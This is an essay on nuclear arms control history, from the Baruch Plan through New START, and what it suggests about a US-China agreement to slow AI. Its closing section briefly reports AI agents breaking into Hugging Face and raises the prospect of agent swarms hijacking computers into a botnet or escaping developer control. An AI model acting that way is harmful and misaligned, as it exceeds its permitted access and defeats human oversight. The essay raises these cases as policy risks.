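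American reluctance is better documented. The army had shrunk quickly after the war, Soviet troops were still in Europe, and many officials saw the bomb as the only thing that could balance them. They also expected the American monopoly to last a long time. Groves usually said 20 years, based partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium that people who disagreed with him couldn't examine. The Soviet test came less than three years after the vote. If officials had expected that, they might have seen the monopoly as something to trade while it was still valuable. Baruch and his advisers, believing it would last for decades, preferred no agreement to further concessions.

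A third explanation is that inspection threatened a closed society. Zaidi and Dafoe apply a more general argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that monitoring thorough enough to reassure one side may expose the other to attack. This was a practical worry in 1946, because several American generals favoured using force to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb, and they could have used an inspector's list of mines and reactors to choose targets. Stalin also disliked having foreigners in the country for reasons unrelated to the bomb. The international ownership proposed in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report did not really solve this problem, since it might have reduced the number of inspectors but would have put foreign managers in Soviet mines.

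Finally, the American and Soviet governments may not have wanted an agreement badly enough. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946 Washington was negotiating only for propaganda, while Moscow wanted to create bad publicity for the Americans and learn what it could about their programme. The consultants who wrote the March report seem to have been sincere, but most of the people who took it to the UN were not, or sincerely supported only a version that required no concessions from them.

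Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that removing any one cause would not have prevented it. They think success would have required something like a different Soviet leader, less conflict over Europe and Asia, or two countries of equal strength. No one can confirm a judgement like that from a single episode, and they admit they know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones.

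One cause of the failure would have existed even if both governments had been sincere. When only one of two countries has a weapon, any sequence of steps toward international control leaves one of them exposed for a while.

### A halt before the weapon existed

The hydrogen bomb came closer to a fair test of international control, because in 1949 neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had one or knew how to build one. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic explosion to fuse light atoms, and its size has no obvious limit.

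After the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, some American scientists and officials called for a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super". The US Atomic Energy Commission (not the UN body of the same name) consulted its General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired. The eight members who met that October thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of success within five years, but all of them advised against it. They considered the weapon useful mainly for killing civilians in huge numbers, and believed the United States could already answer a Soviet attack with its atomic bombs.

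The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers disagreed about what the United States should promise about the hydrogen bomb. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wrote that the country should never build it and hoped this example would help limit war. In a separate annex, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the bomb "an evil thing considered in any light" but tied American restraint more closely to that of other countries. They wanted the president to invite all countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They argued that the United States could probably detect another country's test even without inspectors, and that it could retaliate with its stockpile of atomic bombs.

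Acheson, by then secretary of state, asked how anyone could persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm "by example". The objection was fair against the six but weaker against Fermi and Rabi, who proposed a mutual pledge and a way to detect violations. The military chiefs said it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon. On 31 January 1950 Truman met his three advisers on the question for about seven minutes, asked whether the Russians could build it, and decided to go ahead. His government had not proposed a pledge to Moscow.

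A ban on the hydrogen bomb might well have failed. A Soviet group that included the physicist Andrei Sakharov, later a dissident, had been working on the weapon since 1948. Sakharov wrote in his *Memoirs* (1990) that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness and carried on regardless. Sakharov was well placed to judge the mood of the programme, but he did not take part in Stalin's deliberations, and he was writing about restraint in general rather than a ban that the Americans could check.

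### The test ban of 1952

The American hydrogen bomb design of 1950 did not work. Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller found a better one early in 1951, and the government scheduled a full-scale test for 1 November 1952. In the spring of 1952, the State Department appointed a panel on disarmament, with Oppenheimer as chairman and Bush as a member. The panel suggested postponing the test and seeking an agreement with the Soviet Union that neither country would ever conduct such a test.

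A ban on testing hydrogen bombs would have been unusually easy to verify. No country could rely on such a complicated weapon without testing it, and the explosion would be very hard to hide. In 1949 American aircraft had picked up radioactive dust from a Soviet bomb of about 22 kilotons. The device the Americans were preparing to test in the Pacific yielded 10.4 megatons, more than 470 times as much. Bush later called the proposed agreement "self-policing", since violations could be detected without inspectors on Soviet soil. It also needed no sequence of steps, because each side only had to refrain from testing. If the Soviets did test, the Americans had a device nearly ready and would have lost only the months they had waited.

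The ban had gaps, because laboratory work could have continued in secret and the line between an atomic and a hydrogen bomb was not always clear. The partial hydrogen bomb that the Soviets tested in 1953 yielded about 400 kilotons, less than the largest purely atomic bomb the Americans had tested by then. The size of an explosion would therefore not always have shown which type had been tested. Dust from the explosion could help, and American scientists did find evidence of fusion in the dust from the Soviet test.

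Bush took the idea to Acheson and also objected to holding the test three days before a presidential election, which would leave the next president to deal with the consequences. But the United States was fighting in Korea, the device was almost ready, and few officials expected Stalin to agree, though again nobody had asked the Soviet Union. When the proposal came up in October, Robert Lovett, the secretary of defence, wanted it dropped at once and any papers about it destroyed. Truman would have preferred to wait until after the election but did not order a delay, and the test went ahead on schedule.

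### Timing, unequal positions and sincerity

The best time to ban the hydrogen bomb lasted only about a year and a half. Before 1951, officials did not know whether it could be built, and by November 1952 the United States had built one. Between those dates both the danger and a simple remedy were clear, but the proposal for a ban came near the end of that period. The Baruch Plan came after the equivalent period for the atomic bomb had ended, so it could succeed only if the United States agreed to disarm and the Soviet Union agreed to stop trying to catch up.

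The two countries' unequal positions would have mattered in 1952 as well. The United States had hundreds of atomic bombs and the Soviet Union a few dozen, so Stalin might have thought that a ban on the hydrogen bomb would preserve his disadvantage. But he was also behind on the hydrogen bomb, and a ban would have stopped the United States just before it pulled further ahead. Both countries would have given up the same future weapon and kept the weapons they had, which made the ban a more even bargain than any proposal from 1946.

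A test ban also depended less on sincerity. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory years before the United States would have to prove that it meant to disarm, and Gromyko's required even more trust from the United States. Either government could have signed a test ban for purely cynical reasons, and the other would still have benefited until a test broke it. It is impossible to say whether Stalin, who died four months after the American test, would have signed.

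## What nuclear arms control later achieved

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on no limits on nuclear weapons for 13 years after Hiroshima. By 1958 both had hydrogen bombs, and neither could hope for a monopoly. Over the next half-century they agreed on many limits, many of them while they were still enemies. People who think an AI slowdown is possible are usually thinking of these agreements.

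| Agreement | What it limited | How countries checked | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing moratorium, 1958 | All nuclear tests | Their own instruments | The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 |
| Hotline, 1963 | Nothing | Nothing to check | Both sides upgraded it several times |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Tests in the air, under water and in space | Their own instruments | Still in force, but testing moved underground |
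| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The spread of the bomb to more countries | International inspectors | Still in force, with one withdrawal |
| SALT I, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites | Expired in 1977 |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Defences against missiles | Satellites | The US withdrew in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All biological weapons | No inspections | The Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale |
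| INF Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspectors and satellites | The US withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |
| START, 1991 | Long-range missiles, bombers and their warheads | Inspectors, satellites and shared data | Expired in 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | The same, at lower levels | Inspectors, satellites and shared data | Expired in February 2026 |

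### Limits on testing

In the autumn of 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban. They signed nothing and let in no inspectors, yet the halt lasted almost three years. At the end of August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so within days. In about two months it carried out dozens of tests, including the largest man-made explosion in history, at roughly 50 megatons.

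A series like that takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers had probably been getting ready while their diplomats were still negotiating. The Americans could detect the explosions, but they had missed the preparations and had let their own test preparations lapse. They managed a small underground test within about two weeks but did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962. President John F. Kennedy said he would never again offer a moratorium without inspection. A halt without a treaty can last for years, but it favours whichever side is better prepared to end it.

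Later that year the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to war. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of nuclear war at one in three or higher. Finke cites that figure to explain why governments later accepted inspections they might otherwise have considered too expensive or intrusive. During the crisis, messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had taken hours to arrive, so in June 1963 their governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, known as the hotline. The agreement set no limits on weapons that either side could have secretly broken.

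The Partial Test Ban Treaty followed in August. The negotiators had been working on a ban on all tests, but an underground explosion can look like an earthquake. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to investigate suspicious tremors, and the Soviet Union offered two or three. They left underground tests out of the treaty and banned the rest, which each side could detect without inspections on the other's territory. The treaty ended most of the radioactive fallout that had alarmed the public, but it did little to slow the arms race. The United States carried out more than half of its nuclear tests after signing it.

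### Keeping the bomb from spreading

Kennedy warned in March 1963 that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers. There were four then and there are nine now: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty deserves part of the credit. It lets the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons, on condition that they pursue disarmament. The other members promise not to build one and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear plants. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. It is hard to say how many more countries would have built bombs without the treaty, because Kennedy was describing what might happen if nobody acted, and American promises of protection also gave West Germany and Japan less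 reason to want a bomb.

The United States and the Soviet Union could cooperate on this treaty during the Cold War because both wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that arms control in general helped the two superpowers contain challenges to their joint dominance. The treaty is therefore limited evidence of how a leader and its closest follower would deal with each other. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, host Sebastian Mallaby suggests that the treaty could become a model for AI. That would work best if Washington and Beijing both saw themselves as leaders with a shared interest in holding back everyone else.

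### Limits on missiles

SALT I, named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, set the first limits on the superpowers' deployed nuclear weapons. An interim agreement froze launchers for long-range missiles for five years. The United States could have up to 1,054 on land and 710 on submarines, and the Soviet Union up to 1,618 and 950. The Americans could accept lower limits because they had more bombers and were ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile. The agreement didn't limit warheads, so both sides kept adding them, and the world's total rose until the mid-1980s.

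The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed on the same day, limited each country to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, and a later amendment reduced this to one. Both sides accepted the limits because each expected the other to respond to missile defences by building more missiles. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, finds that President Richard Nixon's government sought advantage as well as disarmament and stability. The Soviet Union was building missiles faster, and Nixon's missile defence programme had only narrowly survived a Senate vote, so he was trading away defences he might not have been able to build.

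The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty abolished a class of missiles. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 of them and the United States 846. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) then limited each country to 6,000 warheads under its counting rules, and New START lowered the limit to 1,550 deployed warheads.

The world had more than 70,000 nuclear warheads at its peak in the mid-1980s, according to The Standard's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons*. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that it had about 12,187 by January 2026. Treaties account for only part of this fall of more than 80 per cent. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, promised similar cuts eight days later, without a treaty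 or inspectors. Most of the world's reductions also came after the Cold War, when neither country expected an attack from the other.

The total includes 2,442 retired warheads waiting for dismantlement, so it obscures a recent increase in warheads available for use. Their number has risen from a low of 9,272 in 2017 to 9,745, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026).

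### Why countries resist inspection

Arms races are expensive, so two rivals should usually prefer an agreement that leaves them equally strong at a lower cost. Yet such agreements are rare. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) think fear of cheating can't be the whole explanation, because a country could remove its rival's fear by letting in enough inspectors. But, as in 1946, inspection thorough enough to detect cheating may also expose the inspected country to attack.

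In their model, one country might arm in secret while another watches it. If we ignore the lower value of later payoffs, secret arming doesn't pay as long as

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other country detects an attempt that hasn't succeeded yet. S is what the agreement is worth to a country that might cheat, G is what that country would gain from the new weapon, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is what a cheating country expects to lose, since the other country finds out either by detecting the attempt or by facing the finished weapon.

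Suppose that S is 10, G is 60 and k is 1. If secret arming has a 10 per cent chance of success, the other country needs at least a 44 per cent chance of detecting an attempt. If the chance of success rises to 15 per cent, the other country needs about a 76 per cent chance of detection. But if monitoring reveals too much, the other country would do better to attack or build more weapons than to keep the agreement. If that happens once the chance of detection reaches 60 per cent, the two countries can make a deal when secret arming has a 10 per cent chance of success, but not when it has a 15 per cent chance.

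Rivals can therefore agree without inspectors if satellites and spies are good enough to deter cheating. If they aren't, the rivals need a form of inspection that reveals cheating without revealing too much else. In the model, if inspection exposed no other secrets, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon, because with perfect monitoring a country whose rival cheated would be no worse off than without an agreement.

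Coe and Vaynman test the theory on SALT I, which needed no inspectors. The United States had proposed freezing missile numbers in 1964, and the talks failed. Coe and Vaynman attribute SALT I's success in 1972 to better satellites, which could monitor missiles in fixed silos. But the balance between the two countries had also changed. In 1964 the United States had several times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union, so a freeze would have made Soviet inferiority permanent. By 1972 the Soviet Union had caught up. Satellites were probably necessary for SALT I, but the comparison doesn't establish whether they were enough.

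The INF Treaty is a better test because the two sides argued openly about inspection. The missiles were small and mobile, so satellites could lose track of them. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections at any time and place. Moscow feared that inspectors would study its other missiles. American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept such inspections themselves, since Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar.

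In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans proposed continuous access to only one missile factory. They designed a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but not enough to make the treaty worthless.

Politics had changed along with the technology. Gorbachev came to power in 1985, and the Soviet leadership decided that its generals were resisting inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. So how dangerous inspection looks depends partly on who is judging. Still, arguments about inspection delayed the treaty after negotiators had settled most of its other terms, which is good evidence that the problem was real.

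### A ban without inspections

In 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, a complete ban with no inspections, so they couldn't check whether the others complied. Nixon had already given up American biological weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers saw little military use for them.

The Soviet Union then expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in supposedly civilian research institutes. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist who defected to Britain in 1989 revealed how large the programme was, and President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted the violation in 1992.

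Coe and Vaynman's theory explains why the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections. A laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons, so inspectors would have needed access to many sensitive sites. Negotiators drafted an inspection system in the 1990s, but the United States rejected it in 2001, partly to protect commercial and military secrets. The theory is less able to explain why anyone signed. The most likely reason is that the United States had already decided it didn't need biological weapons and so gave up little by promising not to build them, whereas few governments think they don't need AI.

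No country has formally withdrawn from the convention, as Finke notes, but a country that can cheat without being caught has no reason to withdraw.

### How the missile treaties ended

The United States left the ABM Treaty openly. President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice in December 2001 because he wanted defences against terrorists and smaller hostile states. Russia was too weak to stop him. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia abandoned START II, another treaty, which had never come into force.

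The INF Treaty ended amid accusations of cheating. In 2014 the United States said Russia had tested a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, after both countries destroyed the missiles it banned, so neither had inspectors in place to settle the dispute. American officials also complained that the treaty left China free to build the same kind of missile. The United States withdrew in August 2019.

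New START broke down more gradually. Inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation over American support for Ukraine, and both countries stopped exchanging data. American officials still found no large-scale activity above the limits. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, they thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit in 2024, a judgement they based only on satellites and other intelligence.

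The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two countries had used in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep its central limits informally for another year, without inspections. Trump called this a good idea, but his government never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). For the first time since 1972, no treaty limited the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons.

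Trump called New START "a badly negotiated deal" and said Russia was grossly violating it, in a statement quoted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2026). Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, objected that it left out Russia's short-range weapons. He also said a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate" now that the United States faced several, RFE/RL reported. These objections are serious, but they don't explain why keeping the old limits for a year while negotiating better ones would have been worse than having no limits.

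### What has followed

Neither country has announced a rapid build-up so far. A few days after the limits expired, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said his country would respect them for as long as the United States did. In July the Russian envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, acknowledged that Washington had not announced an increase in warheads, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Гатилов* (2026). But he said Washington had confirmed it was ready to add warheads from storage and convert some aircraft back to carrying nuclear weapons.

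This restraint resembles the testing moratorium of 1958 and could end as quickly. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load up to 800 nuclear weapons onto its bombers, many of them within days or weeks. Over many months it could add another 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines. Russia could add about 400 to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. If both countries loaded as many as they could, their deployed arsenals might nearly double. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned the Senate that Russia could add warheads faster if Washington began a build-up.

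Others think the United States should expand its nuclear arsenal anyway. CSIS's *Three Truths About the End of New START* argues for a more varied and somewhat larger American force, on the grounds that the country would start any new arms race from behind.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no negotiations on limits, and Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Their declaration repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In 2022 the same three countries, with Britain and France, had said the same and also endorsed the goal of a world without nuclear weapons. Arms Control Today's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*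 (2026) says those five countries have held a regular dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010 without any tangible result on arms control.

### The thin record between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have never agreed to limit their nuclear forces. China denounced the 1963 test ban as a fraud designed to keep it from getting nuclear weapons, and tested its first the following year. It later joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 1996 both countries signed a ban on all nuclear tests, though neither has ratified it.

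Attempts to go further have been brief. In 2020 Trump's first administration tried to bring China into its talks with Russia, but China refused. American and Chinese officials discussed nuclear weapons in Washington in November 2023, but China suspended the talks in 2024 over American trade restrictions and arms sales to Taiwan. In February 2026 China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, said that China would not join disarmament negotiations "at this stage" and that Russia and the United States should cut their arsenals first.

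China's main argument is about the size of its arsenal. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that China has about 620 warheads, up from 600 a year earlier, according to Startmag's *Nuclear race*. That is nearly twice the institute's figure for 2020, but only 40 per cent of what New START allowed the United States and Russia each to deploy. An equal limit at the American level would let China more than double its arsenal, while a freeze at present levels would leave it permanently behind, as the freeze proposed in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union.

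A smaller arsenal also makes inspection more dangerous for the country being inspected. A country with thousands of warheads can reveal where many of them are and still retaliate, but China's ability to retaliate depends more on hiding what it has. In 2021 independent researchers found about 300 new missile silos in China on commercial satellite images. The images couldn't show how many silos held missiles, and that uncertainty helps protect China from a first strike. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, Beijing has more to fear from inspectors than Moscow did in 1987.

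To get around this, the Federation of American Scientists suggests that countries help each other count launchers and bombers by satellite, without admitting inspectors. That might work for silos and bombers, but China would still have to accept some kind of limit.

### The conditions for agreement

The Soviet Union wanted to overturn the existing order, yet it signed most of the agreements in the table. This counts against Trachtenberg's argument in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025) that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants a stable world and its rivals want to overturn it. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a rival's intentions don't matter if monitoring is good enough, because the other side can respond before the rival benefits from cheating. Trachtenberg's argument is stronger where monitoring is poor, as the biological weapons case shows.

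Four conditions were often present before the successful agreements. One was a frightening crisis that had made the danger seem real. The test ban came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and the INF Treaty followed a war scare in 1983. But SALT I followed a fairly calm period, so a crisis seems helpful but not essential.

Rough parity mattered most when the two sides were limiting numbers. The Soviet Union refused a freeze when it was far behind and accepted one after it had caught up. It signed the test ban when its arsenal was much smaller than the American one, because a ban on certain kinds of test didn't limit the size of anyone's arsenal.

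The United States and the Soviet Union could also monitor each other with aircraft and satellites, which made the early treaties possible. Even the INF Treaty and START needed inspectors mainly for what satellites couldn't detect.

Finally, the limits let both countries keep their arsenals. Even if the Soviet Union had hidden 100 missiles under SALT I, the United States could still have destroyed it. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden bombs matter much less to a rival that still has bombs of its own. This helps explain why the superpowers could agree on caps after the Baruch Plan for abolishing national arsenals had failed.

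These treaties capped, reduced or confined weapons that already existed, but none stopped the leading powers from building those weapons in the first place. The ABM Treaty came closest, because it banned space-based missile defences, which neither country had deployed, but both were already building defences on the ground. This history is strong evidence that rivals can limit an arms race while they are still rivals, but much weaker evidence that they will stop before they find out what a new weapon can do.

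## Where the comparison between nuclear weapons and AI holds and fails

Nuclear history can guide decisions about AI only if AI and nuclear weapons are alike in the ways that matter. Many people in politics and industry already assume they are. Analysts have compared AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution, contact with extraterrestrials and at least fifty other things, but Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons has become the dominant one.

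### How people use the comparison

The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission, which advises Congress, wanted the government to sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies its top priority rating, so manufacturers would fill those orders before others. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

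Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed" and that the United States had to get there first. He said the work would have to be done through contracts with AI companies, and the commission left the details to the executive branch. So the commissioners adopted the Manhattan Project's urgency but not its structure, in which the government owned the factories.

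A year later Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an order calling for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" (White House, 2025). The mission is quite different from what the commission had proposed. The Department of Energy is building a platform that gives researchers access to federal computers and data, according to Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*. Its purpose is to speed up science with AI, which doesn't require beating China to AGI. The comparison probably came easily because the department and its laboratories grew out of the Manhattan Project.

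Amodei draws his comparison from a later period, the Cold War. In September 2026 he told CBS that the United States and the Soviet Union had "each had 10,000 nuclear missiles pointed at each other" and had still negotiated, according to Fox News' *Anthropic CEO likens AI fight with China to Cold War* (2026). He wants Washington and Beijing to agree on a speed limit for AI. That would go further than the Cold War treaties, because it would slow the development of systems that don't exist yet.

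That same week, a blog post by Liu Shengyu, an engineer at the Chinese company DeepSeek, went viral (translated in Zhang 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). Liu fears a future in which a few companies keep the best AI for themselves. He wrote that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as "letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies", though he admitted he was being dramatic. He said he keeps working on technology that may soon replace him because other companies' models would advance even if he slacked off, so he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race".

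American supporters of a new Manhattan Project worry that China will win the AI race, while Liu worries that an American company will. If engineers and officials in both countries think they are in the position of the Allies in 1942, both countries will race.

Others draw the opposite lesson from the war. An essay in Common Dreams argues against an AI Manhattan Project because scientists justified their work on the bomb by the need to beat Nazi Germany, even though that threat had largely subsided. Opponents of treaties also question whether the arms control that followed the war is a model for AI. RAND's collection of papers on AGI argues that traditional arms control is a poor fit for the technology. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations describes Anthropic's proposal as "an extremely complex process of AI arms control" and argues that the race can't slow down.

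These people can all cite accurate history because they choose different years. A German bomb seemed likely in 1942 but not by the end of 1944, and in 1972 the superpowers signed their first agreements to limit missiles. We have to compare nuclear weapons and AI as technologies to decide which of those years is the best guide to AI.

### What researchers have learned from it

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear past. Hatz searched academic databases and the wider web for works in English, then checked their references for more. She included only works that were mainly about AI's risks or governance and examined a nuclear case or theory closely enough to make recommendations.

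She found four main uses. Some researchers study the 1940s to learn how governments first respond to a powerful technology. Others borrow ideas about strategy. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, for example, adapt mutual assured destruction into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects to deter attempts at dominance. Many look for a model for international institutions, most often the International Atomic Energy Agency. The most recent group studies nuclear power stations, where regulators can require operators to show that risks stay below a set level, and asks whether AI developers should have to do the same.

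Hatz concludes that the analogy is useful even though the technologies differ. It gives people a vocabulary for discussing rivalry and cautionary examples of failed plans, such as Baruch's, and it makes radical proposals easier to take seriously. A paper drawing lessons from the comparison was likely to reach this conclusion, because someone who thought the comparison useless would be unlikely to write one. She is probably still right, because learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful.

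But none of these uses supports a forecast such as "countries will race for AI because they raced for the bomb." That forecast is convincing only if AI shares the properties that made countries race for the bomb and made limits so hard to agree on.

### Materials and copies

A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and a frontier model needs advanced chips, all of which are very difficult to produce. Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls in President Joe Biden's White House, said on a Council on Foreign Relations podcast that five companies make the vast majority of advanced chipmaking equipment. Three are American, one is Dutch and one is Japanese. This similarity between nuclear weapons and AI makes agreement easier, because governments can limit AI by limiting a physical input.

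The comparison is limited partly because AI has no equivalent of critical mass, the minimum amount of material needed for a chain reaction. As algorithms improve, developers can reach the same capability with less compute. If the amount needed halved every year, for example, a data centre one-eighth the size would be enough after three years, so a fixed cap on compute would gradually stop working. Chips are also harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive.

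The small number of suppliers also creates a political problem. All five equipment companies are in the United States or allied countries, so Beijing may suspect that any agreement based on chips is another export control. The Soviet Union could have been similarly suspicious of General Groves's secret effort to buy up the world's uranium.

A trained model is much harder to control than a bomb. Each warhead needs its own plutonium or uranium, but anyone who has a model's files can copy them at almost no cost. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on an ordinary hard drive. It would therefore be nearly impossible to verify compliance with a treaty that required countries to destroy models.

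An agreement therefore has to apply earlier, while developers are still training the model and need many chips. Compute also limits what a country could do with a hidden copy, since running many AI agents takes many chips.

Copying gives countries less reason to race, because being first is worth less if a rival can quickly steal or imitate a new model. On balance, though, copying makes agreement harder, especially on keeping dangerous AI away from everyone else.

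### Many uses, and money to be made

A nuclear warhead has only military uses, while the same AI model can help design a drug or find flaws in a power grid's software. Limits on AI would therefore give up civilian benefits too, and they are harder to define. An inspector who found a large training run might not be able to tell whether it was for hospitals or the army, and it could easily be for both. The RAND experts suggest an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military from civilian applications, but it would face the same difficulty. A slowdown mostly avoids this problem because it applies to the most capable new models whatever their purpose. Hospitals could keep using the models they already have.

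AI's usefulness also gives negotiators something to offer. President Dwight Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme shared civilian nuclear technology with other countries in the 1950s. Under "Chips for Peace", a proposal in Hatz's review, member countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and withhold essential inputs from non-members. The proposal would probably appeal more to countries without frontier companies than to China.

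The nuclear arms race cost both governments money, which gave them a reason to limit it even when they didn't trust each other. That reason is weaker for AI, because developers can sell it and use the revenue to help pay for the next round of development. Still, a limit on new training would let companies keep selling their current models and would save each of them some of the expense of keeping up. The main losers would be companies hoping to overtake the leader and investors who had put in money expecting rapid growth.

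Private ownership further complicates the comparison. Companies such as DuPont worked on the Manhattan Project, but as contractors. According to an essay in the South China Morning Post, the government owned that project but is a "mere tenant" in the Genesis Mission. An article from CAFE calls Genesis "industrial policy with national security branding" and objects that it lets the government choose its corporate partners before settling who owns the results.

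Truman could have stopped work on the bomb with an order, but a president who wanted to slow AI would have to persuade or compel several wealthy companies. Even companies that want to slow down together face legal obstacles, and Amodei says some forms of coordination will need government support. Other companies have used the race to argue against regulation. Abiri quotes OpenAI's warning to American officials in March 2025 about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030".

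All this makes agreement harder, at least on the American side. But private companies reveal far more than Groves did. They publish test results and sell their models to the public, and Amodei has promised outside evaluators the kind of access Anthropic's employees have. A secret government programme would end much of this openness. A president could order a slowdown more easily, but Beijing would find it harder to believe that one was happening.

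### Tests, accidents and loss of control

AI differs from nuclear weapons in two ways that make agreement harder. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and within a month the world knew what such a bomb could do. AI has had no comparable moment. Each new model is somewhat better than the last, so AI has no obvious stopping point and no single test to ban, whereas the hydrogen bomb had both. Several researchers in Hatz's review add that governments lack the agreement about AI's dangers that they had about the bomb's after Hiroshima.

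But the consensus after Hiroshima came too late to prevent anyone from building the bomb. If AI progresses gradually, it can cause small accidents before anyone has a decisive weapon. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about how AI might go wrong. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in the summer particularly alarmed him. Frightening events preceded several of the nuclear treaties, and with AI such an event could come earlier, while there is still time to stop.

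That depends on both governments fearing the same thing. Zhang reports that an Anthropic researcher's resignation alarmed the American public in September but met with scepticism in China. Many commenters on Liu's post dismissed Amodei's warnings as alarmism.

A warhead is dangerous mainly if someone uses it, but an AI system might also escape its developers' control before they finish building it. Amodei worries that within six to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Losing control would also hurt the country that built the system, so each government has a reason to be careful even if it doesn't trust the other. Of all the differences from nuclear weapons, this one does the most to make agreement easier.

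The Manhattan Project's closest equivalent to the risk of losing control of AI was the fear that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists settled that question with calculations. Nobody can calculate the AI risk in the same way, so governments can keep disagreeing about it for years.

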